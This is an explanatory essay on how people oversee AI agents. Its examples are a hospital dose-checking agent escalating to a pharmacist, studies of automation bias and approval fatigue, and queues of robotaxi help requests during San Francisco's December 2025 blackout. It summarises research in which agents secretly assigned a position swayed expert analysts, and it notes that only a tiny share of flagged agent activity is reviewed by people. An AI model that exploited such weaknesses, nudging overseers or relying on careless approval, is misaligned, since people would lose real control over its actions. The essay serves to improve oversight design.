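This before-and-after study can't show that I-PASS caused the whole improvement, because it had no comparison hospitals without I-PASS over the same months. Staff might have become more careful for other reasons, or errors might already have been falling. Unpreventable harm barely changed (last row), which is weak evidence that the hospitals didn't simply admit healthier patients or count less thoroughly. Either would probably have reduced unpreventable harm too. But a general campaign for safer care could also reduce only preventable harm. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, so the benefit may depend on how well a hospital introduces the programme.

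I-PASS also came with training, observation and feedback from senior doctors. A hospital that only copied the five headings into its agents' messages would not be testing the same program.

### What an escalation message must contain

The receiver of an ordinary handoff takes over a task, but the receiver of an escalation may have to make one decision within minutes. The message should therefore put the decision first and contain only what bears on it:

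- the decision, the choices available and the time by which the person must answer
- why the agent may not or cannot decide alone
- the facts that matter, each with its time and a link to its source
- what the agent doesn't know, and who is finding out
- what the agent has already done, and what is on hold
- what will happen if nobody answers
- a way to refuse, ask a question or reach somebody who has seen the patient.

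Here is the dose-checking agent's message, with invented numbers:

> **To the duty pharmacist, 19:00. Please decide by 19:18 on tonight's dose of the blood thinner for the patient in bed 12, aged 71.** The prescribed dose is 80 mg at 20:00. The hospital's limit for her kidney function is 60 mg, and only you may approve an exception or change the dose. Her kidney function was 24 ml/min at 16:10 today, down from 41 yesterday (laboratory record). She weighed 80 kg yesterday (chart). It is unknown whether she received the 08:00 dose. The chart has no entry, and the intensive-care nurse has the question but hasn't answered yet. The 20:00 dose is on hold. Her other eight medicines are within their limits. You can enter the dose you want, withhold tonight's dose, ask a question or decline this request. The ward nurse with the patient is on extension 214. At 19:20, the decision passes to the on-call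 doctor.

She can read this in under a minute. With the nurse's extension, she can make a short call that could reveal the nosebleed nobody has written down. Typing the dose makes her state her decision, much as the receiver does in the last step of I-PASS. An "approve" button would let her agree without reading the number.

The message deliberately leaves out the agent's own proposal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that people record their own view before they see the system's, because seeing a proposal first tends to bias their judgement towards it. The software could show the agent's proposal after the pharmacist has entered hers and ask her to look again if they differ. This takes time, so it wouldn't suit a pilot with only seconds to avoid a collision.

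### Why an approval can mean very little

A person can answer on time without making a decision. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Experience doesn't reliably protect against it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a test in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software.

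Frequent prompts are another cause. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, a study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that the likelihood of accepting a computer reminder fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder in the same visit. Fatigue led these clinicians to dismiss prompts, but for people answering an agent's prompts, the easy response is often to approve. In both cases the response depends less on the prompt's content than it should.

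The third cause is lost awareness of the situation. A pharmacist who checks doses all day knows which patients are getting worse. If agents clear most doses, she first encounters each patient when an agent passes her an exception, which is when she has the least time to learn about them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of problem an irony of automation. As automation improves, people get less practice in the work, and the cases left to them get harder.

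In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make all three causes worse, and summarise the effect as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's work. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and its approval requests come when its own process requires them, whether or not the person is ready to think.

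There is some evidence of this volume inside AI companies. Astera's *В Anthropic доля начинающих технических специалистов снизилась до 9%*, a Russian report on a study of Anthropic's staff, says that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced would take more than half the working week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, after other software has filtered and summarised them.

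Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is smooth and confident, training will reward smooth and confident messages, which make careless approval even easier. The loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. This position paper draws mainly on research into older automation, chatbots and programmers' own reports. It gives good reasons to test human oversight but doesn't estimate how fast that oversight deteriorates.

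Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people have to authorise an agent's actions rather than just judge search results, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to settle. The first argument seems stronger. Drivers improved after a single takeover, so people can clearly learn part of the task. But practice doesn't give the pharmacist more time, and she can't practise on errors she never notices.

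### Where the 86 percent figure comes from

Pistillo and colleagues warn that people who formally authorise decisions may simply approve what agents propose. They cite a trial from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by the Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. In 86 percent of cases, people chose the option their agent had been secretly assigned to favour. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* dates the study's publication to 27 October 2026.

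In the experiment described in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts experienced in working out causes from data had to recommend whether a fictional farmers' cooperative should extend or end an advice programme. Fifty of them used Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an agent. The task involved four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to argue for. The agent was not allowed to distort the data, and it had to give way if the evidence went against its option. The analysts didn't know about the assignments.

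Without any influence, they would have matched the agent's option about half the time, so 86 percent doesn't mean that 86 percent of choices changed. Suppose a share f of choices simply followed the agent and the rest fell evenly between the two options. Then

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86, so f = 0.72.

On that simple model, the agent determined about 72 percent of the choices, still a very large effect. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports a match rate for each choice, ranging from 81 percent on which farms to include to 92 percent on how to measure productivity.

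Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 percent when it agreed. Afterwards, 77 percent used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, but only 15 percent said where the arguments came from. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Asking a pharmacist whether she decided independently is therefore an unreliable way to find out.

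Both options in the trial were defensible every time, so following the agent was never clearly wrong, and the results don't show that experts approve mistakes. An analyst with no strong view had good reason to accept a decent argument. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences. As UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes, the study covered only one task. The 86% figure supports a narrower claim than Pistillo and colleagues draw from it. When both options are defensible and only one is argued for, an expert's agreement adds little independent judgement.

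The agents had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54 percent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favoured something else. If each group had about 25 people, that gap could easily be due to chance. By then, the analysts had calculated results and a threshold for the programme to reach, which probably left less room for persuasion. However, the agent's earlier advice could have affected those results. The hospital's dose limit may protect the pharmacist in a similar way if she checks the kidney result herself and doesn't just accept the agent's reading of it.

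*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes another experiment, in which some of the 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before their final decision, they talked it over with ChatGPT, with another person or with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. People may already know how generous they want to be, whereas few arrive with a fixed opinion about how to weight farm data. Choosing a blood thinner dose is probably more like weighting farm data, at least for an unusual case.

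### Do friction, training and better displays help?

Friction means steps that deliberately slow a person down so that they think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. An AI system made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to wait for the suggestion, ask for it, or make a decision before seeing it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than participants who simply received a suggestion with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance on the AI, and friction mainly helped those who enjoy demanding thinking. The participants weren't experts and no one's health depended on their answers, so the size of the effect on a hospital ward is unknown.

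Mitchell and colleagues accept that better displays would help. They suggest showing related actions together, so that a person can judge the whole piece of work, and having a program check whatever doesn't need judgement. But they argue that explanations alone aren't enough, because people rarely study them closely and a fluent one can increase misplaced trust. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI, though they don't report how much each would help. The pharmacist, for example, could check complete medicines lists without AI on some days, which would keep her in practice and familiar with the ward's patients.

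Extra steps meant to slow people down are useful only if they are rare. If the pharmacist must type a justification for every dose slightly above the limit, she will soon type the same one each time. The hospital should therefore reserve these steps for decisions that could cause serious harm.

A hospital can also measure whether pharmacists still check proposals carefully before approving them. Review times are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a pharmacist who gets faster may be growing careless or more skilled. Her approval record isn't enough to tell which. If one proposal in 500 is wrong, someone who approves everything unread will be right 99.8 percent of the time.

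Planted errors are a better test. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images to see how often the screeners notice them, and that clinical laboratories have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for people who review AI agents' work. On the ward, the software could occasionally insert a wrong proposal and withdraw it as soon as the pharmacist answers, before any order can reach the nurse.

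If the pharmacist caught 17 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from 64 to 95 percent. People also tend to be more alert than usual when they suspect a test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff. The hospital should agree beforehand that missed errors will lead to a break, retraining or fewer requests. Otherwise, a pharmacist may protect herself by rejecting everything that looks unusual.

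## What happens when many agents call for help at once?

When many agents call for help at once, requests arrive faster than people can answer them, and a queue forms. Suppose a hospital's duty pharmacist gets four requests an hour on an ordinary evening and easily keeps up. At 18:30 the laboratory system fails, and the dose-checking agent can't get a recent kidney result for any of 40 patients. It sends her 40 requests within a few minutes. At five minutes each, they take her three hours and 20 minutes to answer.

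Staffing for an ordinary day relies on requests being roughly independent. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless cars, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes on average, so the fleet averages 10 requests a minute. If the cars' problems are unrelated, more than 20 requests arrive in only about one minute out of 600, so a team that can clear 20 a minute hardly ever falls behind.

A power cut gives many cars the same problem at once, so their requests for help become correlated. Even a weak correlation matters in a large fleet. If the correlation between any two cars in a given minute is 0.01, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) rises from 3.1 to 10.4 requests per minute. Minutes with more than 20 requests are then no longer rare.

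### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had hundreds of driverless cars in the city. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to a state regulator that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants give advice that the car's software can use or reject, and they don't steer the car.

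The times below come from the filing and from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), which reports on the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some signals are already dark, but the cars have no notable trouble |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| 16:00 | Waymo tells a newspaper that its service is still running |
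| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 17:46 | The mayor reports a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service |
| 20:24 | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably because it counts stops as cars.

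Some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made most crossings without a long wait. The cars that couldn't cope still blocked streets. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county's transport authority.

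The city's dispatchers couldn't get through either. The city's emergency director testified at a hearing that they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

Robotaxis also blocked one another, as Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the evening. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that staff may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if their system treats every car as independent. If one car is waiting for an answer and two more are stuck behind it, answering those two first won't get any of them moving. If the line of stopped cars extends around a block, it can form a circular wait, with each car blocked by the one ahead.

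Waymo's filing describes requests that reached the assistants and then waited for an answer. This is the company's own account, though one it gave to a regulator. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts initially suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection, which may have happened in places.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. By Waymo's own timeline, it did so 55 minutes after requests rose.

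Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives described a system for ranking problems by urgency, but they didn't say how many extra staff they had hired for surges.

### How a backlog of 300 requests builds up

Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The following numbers are therefore invented.

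Ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 20 a minute. Ordinarily, 10 requests arrive every minute. A power cut raises this to 40 for 15 minutes, after which it returns to 10. Then

backlog at the end of the surge = (40 − 20) × 15 = 300 requests

wait for the last request of the surge = 300 ÷ 20 = 15 minutes

time to clear the backlog = 300 ÷ (20 − 10) = 30 minutes.

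| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 15 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 45 | 0 | none |

A 15-minute surge therefore disrupts the service for 45 minutes. In that time 900 requests arrive, and 780 of them wait more than two minutes. A daily average would hide the problem, because over 24 hours the assistants are busy only 52 percent of the time.

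The calculation is also optimistic. If a crowded, unfamiliar junction takes an assistant 45 seconds instead of 30, the backlog reaches 400 and takes two hours to clear, because the team can barely keep up with ordinary requests. Software that resends unanswered requests would make the queue longer. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

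### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have long used a measure called fan-out for this. Let N be the time a robot can work before it needs attention, and I the time a person then spends on it:

fan-out = (N + I) ÷ I.

A car in the invented fleet drives for 99.5 minutes and then needs half a minute of help, so its fan-out is 200. By this measure, ten assistants could support 2,000 cars, and a company with 1,000 cars seems to have twice the staff it needs. During the surge, each car needs help every 25 minutes, so fan-out drops to 50 and the same ten people can support only 500 cars.

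The fan-out formula uses averages and assumes that the robots need help at different times, so recalculating it for a bad day isn't enough. If all 1,000 cars call for help in the same minute and none calls again for 100 minutes, fan-out is still 200, but the last car waits 50 minutes. Fan-out is useful for comparing two control screens on a quiet day, but it can't show how many people a company needs in a power cut.

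Published staffing ratios have the same weakness. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide and 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. It also published the median signal delay between a car and an assistant, which was 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. These network delays don't include the time a request waits for a free person, which caused the trouble in December.

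One version of SB 1246, a bill before the California Legislature, required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. A later version loosened this to one for every five. At that ratio, the invented fleet would need 200 assistants, who could clear 400 requests a minute, ten times the number that arrive in the surge. On an ordinary day they would be busy 2.5 percent of the time. A limit on waiting times during a specified emergency would probably be a better rule, because a company could meet it by reducing requests as well as by hiring people.

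### When asking more often makes things worse

Each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time, but in a surge it also delays every request behind it. One extra request at the start of the invented surge makes each of the next 900 wait three seconds longer, a total of 45 minutes. The escalation threshold described earlier reflects the downsides of a request only for the agent making it and omits these delays to others.

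Suppose the 600 requests in the surge concern two kinds of crossing. In 300 of them, a car that crosses without help has a 0.5 percent chance of causing serious harm. In the other 300, the chance is 0.1 percent. An assistant's answer removes this risk, but a car that waits more than two minutes for one blocks the road. Blocking the road has a 0.2 percent chance of causing equally serious harm, for instance by holding up an ambulance. Assistants answer requests in the order they arrive.

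| Crossings the cars ask about | Requests that wait over two minutes | Expected cases of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 |
| The 300 riskier ones | 0 | 0.3 |
| All 600 | 520 | 1.04 |

Asking about the riskier crossings is worth it, and the assistants can just keep up with 20 requests a minute. Also asking about the rest more than triples the expected harm. The backlog also delays 260 later requests, which adds 0.52 cases and brings the total to 1.56, almost as bad as never asking.

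With these numbers, asking about everything is worse whenever a long stop has more than about a 0.04 percent chance of causing serious harm. A car parked safely at the kerb might be below that, and one in the middle of a junction is probably above it. A cautious rule such as "when in doubt, ask" can therefore be wrong for the fleet even if it is right for each car on its own.

Agents could be given the length of the queue so that they ask only about their riskiest cases when people are busy. But they would then act alone more often during an unusual event, when their confidence is least reliable. When the queue is long, agents can reasonably ask fewer questions about situations they have already been shown to handle well. In other situations, it's safer to take them out of service.

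### Remedies and their costs

All the effects in this table refer to the invented surge.

| Remedy | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Priority by harm | If one request in ten is urgent, those get an answer almost at once. The last of the others waits 16 minutes instead of 15 | Somebody has to recognise which requests are urgent |
| One answer for identical requests | If three-quarters of the requests are identical and a shared answer goes out after 5 minutes, the queue is gone before minute 8 | A wrong answer affects every car |
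| Wider autonomy | If the cars ask half as often, hardly any backlog forms | Some cars make mistakes that an assistant would have prevented |
| Reserve staff | Ten more assistants after 5 minutes keep the backlog at 100, and it clears about 3 minutes after the surge | The company pays trained people who have little to do on most days |
| Early withdrawal | If requests stop after 10 minutes, the backlog peaks at 200 and clears by minute 20 | Passengers lose their transport |

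Priority by harm delays the other cars surprisingly little, but it depends on information that a stopped car may not have. The car can't easily tell that a fire engine three streets away needs the junction. A dispatcher can, so this remedy also needs a working hotline. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), adopted in April, companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order.

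Priority should also depend on which cars are blocking others. During San Francisco's celebrations on 4 July 2026, a disabled Waymo held up a line of other robotaxis, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Moving that car would have helped more than answering any request from the cars behind it.

A shared answer saves the most work, and Waymo's new way of marking blacked-out regions is close to this. But remote assistants make mistakes. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Suppose assistants get 1 percent of answers wrong. If they answer 450 identical requests separately, four or five cars get bad advice. With one shared answer, there is a 1 percent chance that all 450 do. The company can reduce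 that chance by having several people check the answer, which takes far less time than 450 separate replies. It must also check that the cases are identical. At some junctions in December, police were directing traffic, and a car that treated those as four-way stops could have ignored an officer.

Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* that less human involvement would make the cars safer. He may be right about dark signals, but the 7,000 crossings are weak evidence because an assistant had confirmed some of them first. To support his claim, the company would need results from crossings that the cars made without help, including crowded ones at night.

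Extra staff help only if they start early. If the ten extra assistants start after 15 minutes instead of five, the backlog has already reached 300 and takes another 10 minutes to clear. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman also call for extra permit conditions once a fleet exceeds a certain size. Companies could save money by sharing staff between cities, but an earthquake might affect several of those cities at once.

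Koopman thinks Waymo should have withdrawn its cars sooner. A company can decide in advance to withdraw when the predicted wait for help reaches a set limit. The predicted wait is the number of waiting requests divided by the number staff clear per minute. In the invented surge, it reaches two minutes only two minutes after the surge begins. Withdrawal takes time, though, because the cars may have to cross more dark junctions to reach a parking place. People also depend on the service. Smith, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), accepts keeping robotaxis away from some major events in the short term but not permanently, because a hospital technician still has to get to work.

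None of these remedies helps much if the cars can't act on an answer. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan in China and trapped some passengers for up to two hours. The police blamed a "system failure", and The Express Tribune (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that China suspended new permits for autonomous driving a few weeks later. After such a failure, somebody may have to move each car by hand, but this can go wrong too. San Francisco's mayor wrote that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly did not work as designed on Waymo's cars on 4 July.

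The pharmacist with 40 requests could combine several remedies. She might decide once that the afternoon's kidney results are recent enough for low-risk medicines, which could settle 30 of the requests. She could then order the other ten by how dangerous they are and when each dose is due. At five minutes each, those ten would take 50 minutes, while all 40 would have taken more than three hours. If a dangerous dose was due before she could reach it, the agent would have to pass that request to the on-call doctor straight away.
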